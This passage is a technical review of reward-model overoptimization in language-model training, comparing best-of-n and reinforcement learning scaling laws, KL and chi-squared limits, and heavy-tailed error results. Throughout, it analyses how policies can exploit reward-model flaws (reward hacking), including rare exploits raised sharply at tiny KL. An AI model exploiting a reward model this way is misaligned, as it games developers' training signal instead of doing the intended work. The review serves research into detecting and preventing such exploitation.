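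The limit also doesn't determine how much of the gain is real. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The gain in proxy reward is then split between gold reward and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so gold reward still rises with √KL, at half the slope of proxy reward, and never falls. Since gold reward did fall in their experiments, the reward models' errors can't have been only independent, normally distributed noise.

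Mroueh's inequality also applies to gold reward, and it limits losses in the same way as gains. In the running example, raising the exploit's share to one half lowers average gold reward by 3 points, within a limit of 3.8. A small KL therefore gives some protection if the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with a known σ. Mroueh also assumes that the proxy overestimates more and more as the policy moves away, and from this derives a limit on gold reward that can rise and then fall. This limit describes overoptimization but doesn't really predict it, because the growing overestimate is assumed.

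*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) applies the square-root limit to gold reward in the softer version of best-of-n, when selection uses a proxy. Because this limit is the same for every proxy, it can't be used to distinguish a good proxy from a bad one.

The split data let Bai and colleagues look for exploitation directly. In one set of runs, the two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers took this as a likely sign that the policy had begun to exploit its reward model. The check could miss some exploitation, since two reward models trained on similar data may share flaws. Human ratings of a later series of models also rose less than the reward model predicted, but much of that gap arose because the conversations in training differed from those with the human raters.

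The amount of preference data may set a second limit. Aouad and colleagues model answers as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards, and suppose that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons to learn from, the gain in gold reward satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min( KL, ln(1 + 2pM) )).

The second term arises because the comparisons give no information about an answer they don't include, so choosing such an answer yields only average gold reward. Even with p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this term only from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, which raises the limit by 37%.

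To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on pools of 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M. A curve in ln M did about as well, at 99.0%, though √(ln M) was significantly better for the two larger proxies. Exponential reweighting of the same pools gave similar results, but they didn't train any policies.

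The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth with data more firmly than it supports the model behind the formula. That model treats every uncompared answer as completely unknown, but real reward models generalize to answers they have never seen, as the ones in the experiment did to new prompts. If the formula is roughly right, its limit on gold reward stops rising at a KL of about ln(2pM) nats, while the limit on proxy reward keeps growing with √KL.

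## Does the same KL mean the same exploitation under best-of-n and reinforcement learning?

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n can already be making answers worse while reinforcement learning is still improving them. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran both methods against the same reward models.

### One set of reward models, two methods

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, because people would have had to make many comparisons to detect small differences in quality. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always labeled the better one. In the main runs, the researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for checking. They left out two proxies with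 fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than chance.

The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had first learned to imitate answers written by people. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The main runs had no penalty for KL from the initial policy. For best-of-n, n went up to 60,000. The researchers shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged 0 and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

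One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 both returned a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

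The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. This experiment can't detect any error that the gold model shares with the proxies.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write d for √KL. They found that average gold reward R follows a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

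The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink as the policy moves away from the initial policy.

Gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). Gold reward falls back to the initial policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. Gold reward falls back to the initial policy's level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

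The paper plots the fitted constants but doesn't list their values, so this example uses invented ones. Let α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL in nats | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | −0.42 | 0.90 (peak) |
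| 100 | out of reach | 0.39 |

Best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. At 10 nats it has lost a third of its gain, but reinforcement learning is still improving. A rule to stop at 10 nats would therefore stop best-of-n too late and reinforcement learning too early.

The best-of-n law is better supported. The researchers chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, well. They chose the reinforcement learning law after trying several forms. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very small changes. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) made the slope finite but made predictions at higher KL much worse.

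Neither law has been derived from theory. Both predict that gold reward eventually falls without limit, so neither can hold at every distance if gold reward is bounded. As n grows, the average gold reward of best-of-n must instead level off at the average for the answers with the highest proxy scores. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate their reward model, which theirs could not.

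Larger reward models had a lower β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every reward model size. With α fixed, the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. In the example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the best-of-n peak from 4 to 7 nats and the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 106 nats. A small error in a fitted β can therefore cause a large error in the predicted stopping point for reinforcement learning.

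### Where the extra KL goes

Gao and colleagues explain the difference by how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays near the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous one's result, so the changes build up. Some of these changes raise KL without affecting either reward, like the habitual greeting in the earlier example. The researchers conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. When a reader of their forum summary questioned the choice of KL, they replied that they had used it mostly because earlier work did.

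KL was a much better measure of optimization pressure within a single method. When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward barely changed. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner.

They also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. Gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The comparison between methods may be too, since they mostly used default PPO settings and tested one main set of prompts.

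In the earlier summarization work that Bai and colleagues cited, people rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally when the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, but the PPO policy was further from the initial policy in KL. The trained policies ended between 1.8 and 19 nats away, generally further with lower KL penalties. Best-of-512 is only 5.2 nats away. The researchers mentioned the ratings without publishing the numbers, so it isn't clear how close the match was.

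### Matching by proxy score

In that comparison, proxy reward predicted human ratings better than KL did. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL.

Two differences remained. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

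Best-of-n changes an answer's probability only according to its score. If two kinds of answer have the same score, their relative frequencies stay as they were in the initial policy. Reinforcement learning can change those relative frequencies because it updates weights that affect many answers at once.

Suppose we add a rare excellent answer to the running example, one that scores 10 on both scales and is as likely as the exploit under the initial policy. When best-of-n reaches an average proxy reward of 8, half of its answers are ordinary answers worth 6, a quarter are the exploit and a quarter are the excellent answer, so the average gold reward is 5.5. A reinforcement learning run with the same average proxy reward may have found only the exploit, for an average gold reward of 3, or only the excellent answer, for an average of 8. Equal proxy reward therefore doesn't guarantee equal exploitation,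 even with the same reward model and starting point.

The runs with a KL penalty show the same problem within reinforcement learning. At a given KL, the penalty raised proxy reward but made no measurable difference to gold reward, so comparing penalized and unpenalized runs would be misleading at equal proxy reward but not at equal KL. Proxy reward was the better guide for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, so neither measure was best for both comparisons in this experiment.

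### Why best-of-n gets so much from each nat

Khalaf and colleagues judge methods that select among samples against exponential reweighting, the method with the highest average proxy reward for its KL.

The density ratio of best-of-n, which is n uⁿ⁻¹ at score quantile u, can also be written as

n uⁿ⁻¹ = n × exp((n − 1) ln u).

So best-of-n is exactly exponential reweighting, exp(λ × score), with ln u as the score and λ = n − 1. People more often measure success by the win rate against fresh draws from the initial policy, for which the score is u itself. When n is large, nearly all winners have u close to 1, where ln u is almost equal to u − 1, so best-of-n is also very close to the optimum for the win rate.

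The gap is small even at low n. Best-of-4 reaches an 80% win rate at a KL of 0.636 nats, and the optimal policy reaches the same win rate at 0.617 nats. For best-of-64, the difference is about 0.0001 nats. In examples by Beirami and colleagues, the curve of win rate against KL for best-of-n was also close to the optimal one.

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra samples for each prompt. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same average score. A developer could use it to approximate the result of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without training a separate model for each penalty strength.

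Real reinforcement learning often falls short of that ideal. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites experiments from 2023 in which best-of-n often had a better win rate for its KL than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Best-of-n is already near the highest average proxy reward possible for its KL. If a trained policy has the same proxy reward as best-of-n but three times the KL, about two thirds of its KL comes from changes that didn't raise its average proxy reward.

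This efficiency applies only to the proxy reward. If high proxy rewards come from exploits, best-of-n also reaches those exploits at a low KL, so a method that needs less KL for a given proxy reward is not necessarily safer.

### The shapes a gold-reward curve can take

Khalaf and colleagues list four ways average gold reward can respond as best-of-n gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call "reward grokking"). Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n describes the reward hacking pattern.

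To produce this pattern on purpose, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to gold reward for all but the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. Gold reward rose at first and then fell. Even when the proxy and gold reward disagreed on only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned softer version of best-of-n got about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50.

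They state that gold reward can change direction at most once, whatever the gold reward is, as long as it is bounded. That is too general. Suppose gold reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all the others. Average gold reward then goes as follows:

| n | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 |

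It rises, falls and rises again. The proof counts how often a certain function changes sign, using a theorem that requires the function to be fixed, but this function changes with n. The four patterns are the only possible ones if gold reward, plotted against the proxy quantile, changes direction at most once. That condition may often hold, but a developer can't check it for answers too rare to have appeared in the samples.

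Under exponential reweighting, as λ increases, average gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and gold reward among the current policy's answers. Gold reward therefore rises as long as answers with higher proxy reward tend to have higher gold reward, and it peaks when the covariance falls to zero. Khalaf and colleagues derive a condition of this type for soft best-of-n, and similar ones for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, and use them to tune the strength of selection.

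They tested the tuning with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When gold reward rose and then fell, the tuned settings were close to the peak. But the tuning needs gold scores for a sample of answers, so developers can't use it when gold reward is unavailable. The KL at the peak also depends on how proxy and gold reward are related at each score, which can't be determined from n or KL.

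### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They train the policy to raise the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, relative to the initial policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods follow the same law.

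They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried three algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven settings for how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. Their gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, as they had with separate reward models. With a loose limit on KL, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse as KL kept growing.

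The reinforcement learning law fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic curve in √KL, which is the shape of the best-of-n law, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results therefore support using √KL as the scale, but they don't show which law is right or that the logarithm in the reinforcement learning law is specific to reinforcement learning.

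IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO and SLiC, and it generally ended at a lower KL for the same setting. The 1-billion-parameter models began to overoptimize almost immediately, whereas in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, policy size hardly affected the KL at the peak. One likely reason is that their reward model was separate and stayed the same. In direct alignment, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model.

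Proxy reward can't replace KL as the measure here because the two contain the same information. The implicit reward for an answer is a constant times ln(new probability / initial probability), so its average over the new policy's answers is the same constant times the KL. Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred answer in each pair. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no clear relationship with the win rate.

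### How many nats the data can support

The peak also moves with the amount of preference data. In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization. Reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as much new data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't.

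Fresh data during training should help too. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the effect of training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Suppose each round covers a distance of d/k, the distances add up, and α and β stay the same. The total gold reward is then

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Compared with a single round, this adds βd ln k. In the invented example, splitting the 20 nats into four rounds would raise gold reward from 0.90 to 2.14. The total distance would be the same, but each reward model would be used for only a small part of it. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and they expect the law to fail when rounds are very short.

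The limit on gold reward that Aouad and colleagues derived grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. It also suggests how large K should be for a given amount of data. They recommend raising K in step with ln(pM), where p is again the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget would waste some of the data, and a larger one would risk overoptimization.

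Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n also needs about ten times as many samples to increase its KL by 2.3 nats, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The rule is less useful for choosing an actual number of nats. To show how much gain is achievable, the researchers construct a case in which M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) answers, so 300,000 comparisons give a complete ranking of about 775 answers. Their upper bound allows for up to 2M different answers, or 600,000. Even if every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), data could therefore become the limit anywhere from about 6.7 to 13.3 nats. A realistic p would lower both figures, but nobody knows p for real prompts.

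The formula fit the growth of the gold-reward peak almost as well for the two larger proxies as for the smallest, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. It still explained about 95% to 96% when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. Gold scores for the four prompts they examined weren't normally distributed, so the formula seems to work even when its assumptions don't fully hold.

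But these fits are for the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the recommended budget. The proofs also don't establish a point where gold reward starts to fall, because they assume the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward from the available comparisons. With such a proxy, average gold reward equals average proxy reward, so increasing KL eventually stops raising gold reward but never lowers it. A real proxy can have errors that make gold reward fall, and the peak depends on those errors as well as on the amount of data.

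The experiments also left out policy training. PPO can increase KL by many nats through changes that don't affect the score, so its peak may come at a much higher KL than best-of-n's with the same reward model. A developer who finds the safe number of nats with best-of-n would have to measure it again for reinforcement learning, and again after retraining the reward model on a different amount of data.

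## Can a policy exploit a flaw severely at small KL?

A policy can produce an exploit thousands of times more often than before optimization at a KL divergence below 0.1 nats. Whether average gold reward falls depends on how extreme the scores can get, which KL doesn't measure.

### The least KL an exploit requires

Suppose an exploit has probability p under the initial policy and q under the new one. As before, any change in the relative odds among the other answers would only add to the KL, so the least possible KL is

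KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Raising an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.082 nats. The first term is 0.01 × ln 10,000, or 0.092 nats, and the second is −0.010. A model that writes a million answers a day would go from giving the exploit about once a day to 10,000 times a day.

Best-of-10,000 reaches the same frequency if the exploit has the highest score, because about 1% of its pools contain the exploit. But its KL can be as high as 8.2 nats, 100 times the minimum. In the other 99% of pools it returns the best ordinary answer, and nearly all of its KL comes from that selection. A limit of 1 nat would rule out best-of-10,000 and allow the targeted change, although both produce the exploit equally often.

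An exploit's rarity adds little to the minimum KL, because p appears only inside a logarithm that is multiplied by q. Raising its frequency from one in a trillion to 1% takes 0.22 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10⁶⁰ draws to find the 20-token string, but a policy can produce it 1% of the time with a KL of only 1.3 nats.

Averaging KL over prompts can hide even more. If a policy gives the one-in-a-million exploit every time on 1% of prompts and changes nothing else, the KL is 13.8 nats on those prompts but 0.14 nats averaged over all prompts.

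The formula gives a minimum, and training may not make a change that targeted. If the exploit scores 4 points above everything else, raising it to 1% adds 0.04 points to the average proxy reward. If ordinary scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, reweighting the ordinary answers at the same KL adds 0.4 points. Training for average proxy reward therefore favors ordinary improvements at first, unless the exploit's score is far more extreme.

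### Unlimited proxy reward at vanishing KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study far more extreme scores in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write proxy reward as gold reward plus an error, and ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

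They prove in their first theorem that if the initial policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that limit.

To prove it, pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Leave the relative odds on each side of the threshold unchanged. The answers above t score at least t, so they contribute at least c/t × t = c to the average, wherever the threshold is. The KL is at most about

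(c/t) × S(t),

where S(t) is the surprisal of scoring above t, minus the log of its initial probability. With a heavy tail, S(t) grows more slowly than t, so S(t)/t shrinks toward zero. Moving the threshold outward therefore reduces the KL toward zero while the gain stays near c or above, and c can be as large as we like.

As an example, let the initial probability of a score above t be 1/t³, and let c = 10. The average proxy reward then rises by about 15 points in every row of this table:

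| Threshold t | Initial probability of a score above t | New probability | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The trick fails with light tails. If the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, then S(t) = t, and a gain of c takes about c nats whatever the threshold. With normally distributed scores, S(t) is roughly t²/2, so each point of reward requires more KL when the policy relies on more extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed reward, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the gain goes to zero as KL does. This agrees with the square-root limit for sub-Gaussian scores.

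A third theorem extends the result to language models. The construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on the response's score, so the KL between the distributions over whole responses equals the KL between the score distributions.

Together, the theorems show that if gold reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have almost no KL and enormous proxy reward, but no better gold reward than the initial policy. The paper's title calls this "catastrophic", which is a strong word, since gold reward needn't fall. But if losses of gold reward are heavy-tailed, as they might be for an agent whose worst actions do enormous damage, the first theorem applies to the losses, and a small KL no longer limits average harm.

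These theorems show that such policies exist, not that training finds them. The researchers think that with a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, which could allow gold reward to grow too. They worry more about training that holds KL at a target. Once a policy exploits a flaw on a small share of its answers, it can raise average proxy reward by making those exploits more extreme, without increasing KL. Spot checks would mostly show normal answers, but developers could easily notice the extreme scores in the training logs if they looked at the highest scores as well as the average.

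### Light tails and independent errors

With light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion, provided that the error is independent of gold reward. Exponential reweighting, the optimum under a KL penalty, shows why. It multiplies each answer's probability by

exp(λ × proxy) = exp(λ × gold) × exp(λ × error).

If gold reward and error are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of gold reward. Gold reward then rises exactly as if it had been the target, and if it is unbounded, its average grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

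The researchers prove a similar pair of results without KL, for a search that accepts any answer whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. When the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average gold reward returns to its initial level as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy score then almost always comes from a huge error rather than from high gold reward. When the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, average gold reward grows without limit, again assuming that gold reward has no upper bound.

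Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't enough to assume instead that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of gold reward. As a counterexample, suppose gold reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with gold reward between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other answers get no error. Almost all answers with extreme proxy scores then come from the middle group, because only their scores include an error. The paper says that the average gold reward of answers above a proxy score threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because the best answers in the middle group need the smallest errors to pass. In either case, average gold reward stops growing.

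Gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so real errors do seem to depend on it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones they sampled do not.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

To check the tails of the score distributions, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, each up to 133 tokens long.

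The smaller model's scores on random strings looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. For the Llama texts, the researchers also used the Hill estimator, which measures the heaviness of a tail from the largest values in a sample. The estimate should stabilize if the tail is heavy, and it didn't. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers reasonably give more weight to the Llama texts, because a language model is a more realistic initial policy than random tokens. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring token sequences also found none whose score was high enough to justify its KL.

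This is decent evidence against heavy tails in the range that sampling reaches. It is weaker evidence about rare exploits, because a sample of 16,000 texts has a 1.6% chance of including a given one-in-a-million answer. The measurements are also of proxy reward, while the theorems about gold reward concern the error, which nobody measured. The researchers argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if another heavy tail cancelled them.

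A reward model with a limited input length can't strictly have a heavy tail, because it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. That limit doesn't help much if the highest score is enormous. In practice, whether a policy can exploit a flaw severely at small KL depends on whether scores keep rising fast enough, relative to surprisal, over the range the policy can reach.

### What a limit on scores guarantees

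A developer can enforce a ceiling by clipping rewards or passing them through a function that levels off. Researchers who train agents on Atari games clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can create a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

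Suppose the proxy's error (proxy minus gold) always lies within a range of width W. The gap between average proxy and gold reward can then grow by at most W times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

growth in the gap ≤ W√(KL/2).

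Mroueh and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* use this inequality to limit gains in a bounded reward. The inequality also applies to the error, and it requires no assumption about independence, tails or how the policy was produced.

How loose the bound is depends on how common the flaw was to begin with. In the running example, the exploit has an error of 10 and everything else has none, so W = 10. Raising a one-in-a-million exploit to 1% takes 0.082 nats. The bound is then 2.0 points, but the gap grows by only 0.1 points, so the bound is 20 times too high. If the flaw already affects 40% of answers and training raises this to 60%, the KL is 0.081 nats and the gap grows by 2.0 points, almost exactly the bound. Flattery or padding might behave like this. At nearly the same KL, a common flaw can therefore do 20 times as much average damage as the rare exploit.

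The bound also stops being informative at 2 nats, where it reaches W, the most the gap could ever grow. It guarantees growth below a tenth of W only when the KL is below 0.02 nats, far less than the 10 or so nats that reinforcement learning often uses. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats, for which Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 1.7W. Mroueh also bounds the total variation distance of best-of-n directly, and for n = 1,000 that bound is 0.99. Even without the looseness of Pinsker's inequality, then, a limit on the range of errors gives almost no protection at that strength.

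### Measures that respond to large density ratios

KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so an answer that has become 10,000 times more likely counts as only 9.2 in that average. Several researchers have proposed measures that give such answers more weight.

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the new policy's outputs and subtracts 1. (Some papers, including the one by Huang and colleagues, use half of this value.) For best-of-n, the ratio at score quantile u is n uⁿ⁻¹, and its average over winners is

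∫ n² u²ⁿ⁻² du = n²/(2n − 1).

Subtracting 1 gives a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For best-of-1,000 this is about 499, while the KL is 5.9 nats. Mroueh proves that this formula, like the KL formula, is an upper limit when answers can tie.

Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ new(y)^α × initial(y)^(1 − α).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + chi-squared) at α = 2, and approaches the log of the largest density ratio as α grows further. Higher orders give large ratios more weight, so orders below 1 give them less weight than KL does. Mroueh uses orders below 1 to tighten the limit on reward gains when the new policy's scores are also known to be sub-Gaussian.

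The strictest option is to cap the density ratio directly, so that no answer becomes more than M times likelier. Here is how these measures compare for an exploit that starts at one in a million and has the highest score, assuming no ties in best-of-n:

| | Targeted change | Best-of-1,000 | Best-of-10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final share of the exploit | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| KL in nats | 0.08 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
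| Chi-squared | 100 | 499 | 4,999 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, in nats | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Largest density ratio | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Only the largest density ratio ranks the three policies correctly by how often they give the exploit. The targeted change gives the exploit ten times as often as best-of-1,000, but its KL is about 70 times smaller. Its chi-squared divergence is also smaller, by a factor of five.

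Each measure also needs a different assumption about the proxy's errors on the initial policy's answers. A limit on KL controls the gap if the errors have light tails. A limit on chi-squared requires only a finite standard deviation, because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

growth in the gap ≤ (standard deviation of the error) × √(chi-squared).

Capping the density ratio at M requires even less, because the average size of the error can then grow by at most a factor of M.

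In the heavy-tailed example, chi-squared rises from 10,000 to 1 million as the threshold moves outward and KL falls toward zero, so a limit on chi-squared would rule out the trick. For the targeted change in the running example, the error has a standard deviation of 0.01 points and √(chi-squared) is 10. Their product gives a bound of 0.1 points, which equals the actual growth, compared with 2.0 from Pinsker's inequality. However, a developer's sample would probably miss the exploit, as with σ in the square-root limit.

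### Guarantees from correlation

Developers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary cases. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into an assumption: proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation r under the initial policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with less gold reward than the initial policy had. Their main theorem, with both gains in units of the initial standard deviation, is

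gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared) ].

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to gold reward and an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the remainder's average can grow. If the right-hand side is positive, gold reward must have risen. The theorem doesn't require independent errors or light tails, but the new policy must not do anything that has zero probability under the initial policy.

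The guarantee is quite weak for strong optimization. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9, which is high for a reward model. Best-of-4 raises proxy reward by 1.03 standard deviations at a chi-squared of 1.3, so gold reward must rise by at least 0.6 standard deviations. For best-of-64, the proxy gain is 2.34 but the subtracted term is 2.44, so the bound no longer ensures any rise in gold reward. Chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the subtracted term would then be at least 21 standard deviations, while the proxy gain could be at most about 4.5 for normal scores.

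Laidlaw and colleagues use the theorem mainly to argue for replacing the KL penalty with one on √(chi-squared). In their RLHF test, a larger reward model served as the gold reward. The initial policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best penalty strength for each method, policies trained with the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and those trained with the KL penalty scored 16.81. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27. The researchers chose the penalty strengths by gold reward, which a developer usually can't do.

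Their results in simulated control tasks depend more on what the penalty compares. For a chatbot that writes a single response, comparing distributions over responses is enough. For an agent that acts over many steps, a slight change in its actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the initial policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The initial policy scored −72.6 (higher is better). With penalties on actions, the best scores were −73.4 for KL and −74.8 for chi-squared. When the penalty compared how often the policies reached each combination of situation and action, KL scored −48.9 and chi-squared scored −47.6. The two penalties performed similarly in this task, but chi-squared did much better in a small grid world when both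 compared the situations reached.

### Guarantees from small errors

Huang and colleagues compare a method's gold reward with that of a good target policy. They write ε² for the proxy's mean squared error on the initial policy's answers, and measure how far the target is from the initial policy by its average density ratio C, which is 1 + chi-squared. They prove that no method that only samples answers and reads their scores can guarantee a gold reward closer to the target's than √C × ε, up to a constant factor.

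Best-of-n can fall short of this. It can make an answer up to n times more likely, so the reward model's mean squared error on the selected answers can reach n times ε². As n grows, the resulting loss of up to √n × ε eventually outweighs the benefit of more samples. Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate therefore lowers that bound by a factor of about 100, compared with 1,000 for the optimum.

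Huang and colleagues propose sampling instead from the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty. This policy multiplies an answer's probability by a multiplier that is zero below a cutoff score and rises linearly above it. Under a KL penalty the multiplier rises exponentially, and they cite an earlier proof that no penalty strength then achieves the same guarantee in general. Their method matches the optimum up to a constant factor, and the guarantee holds however many samples it draws. But it assumes bounded rewards, and the ideal penalty depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

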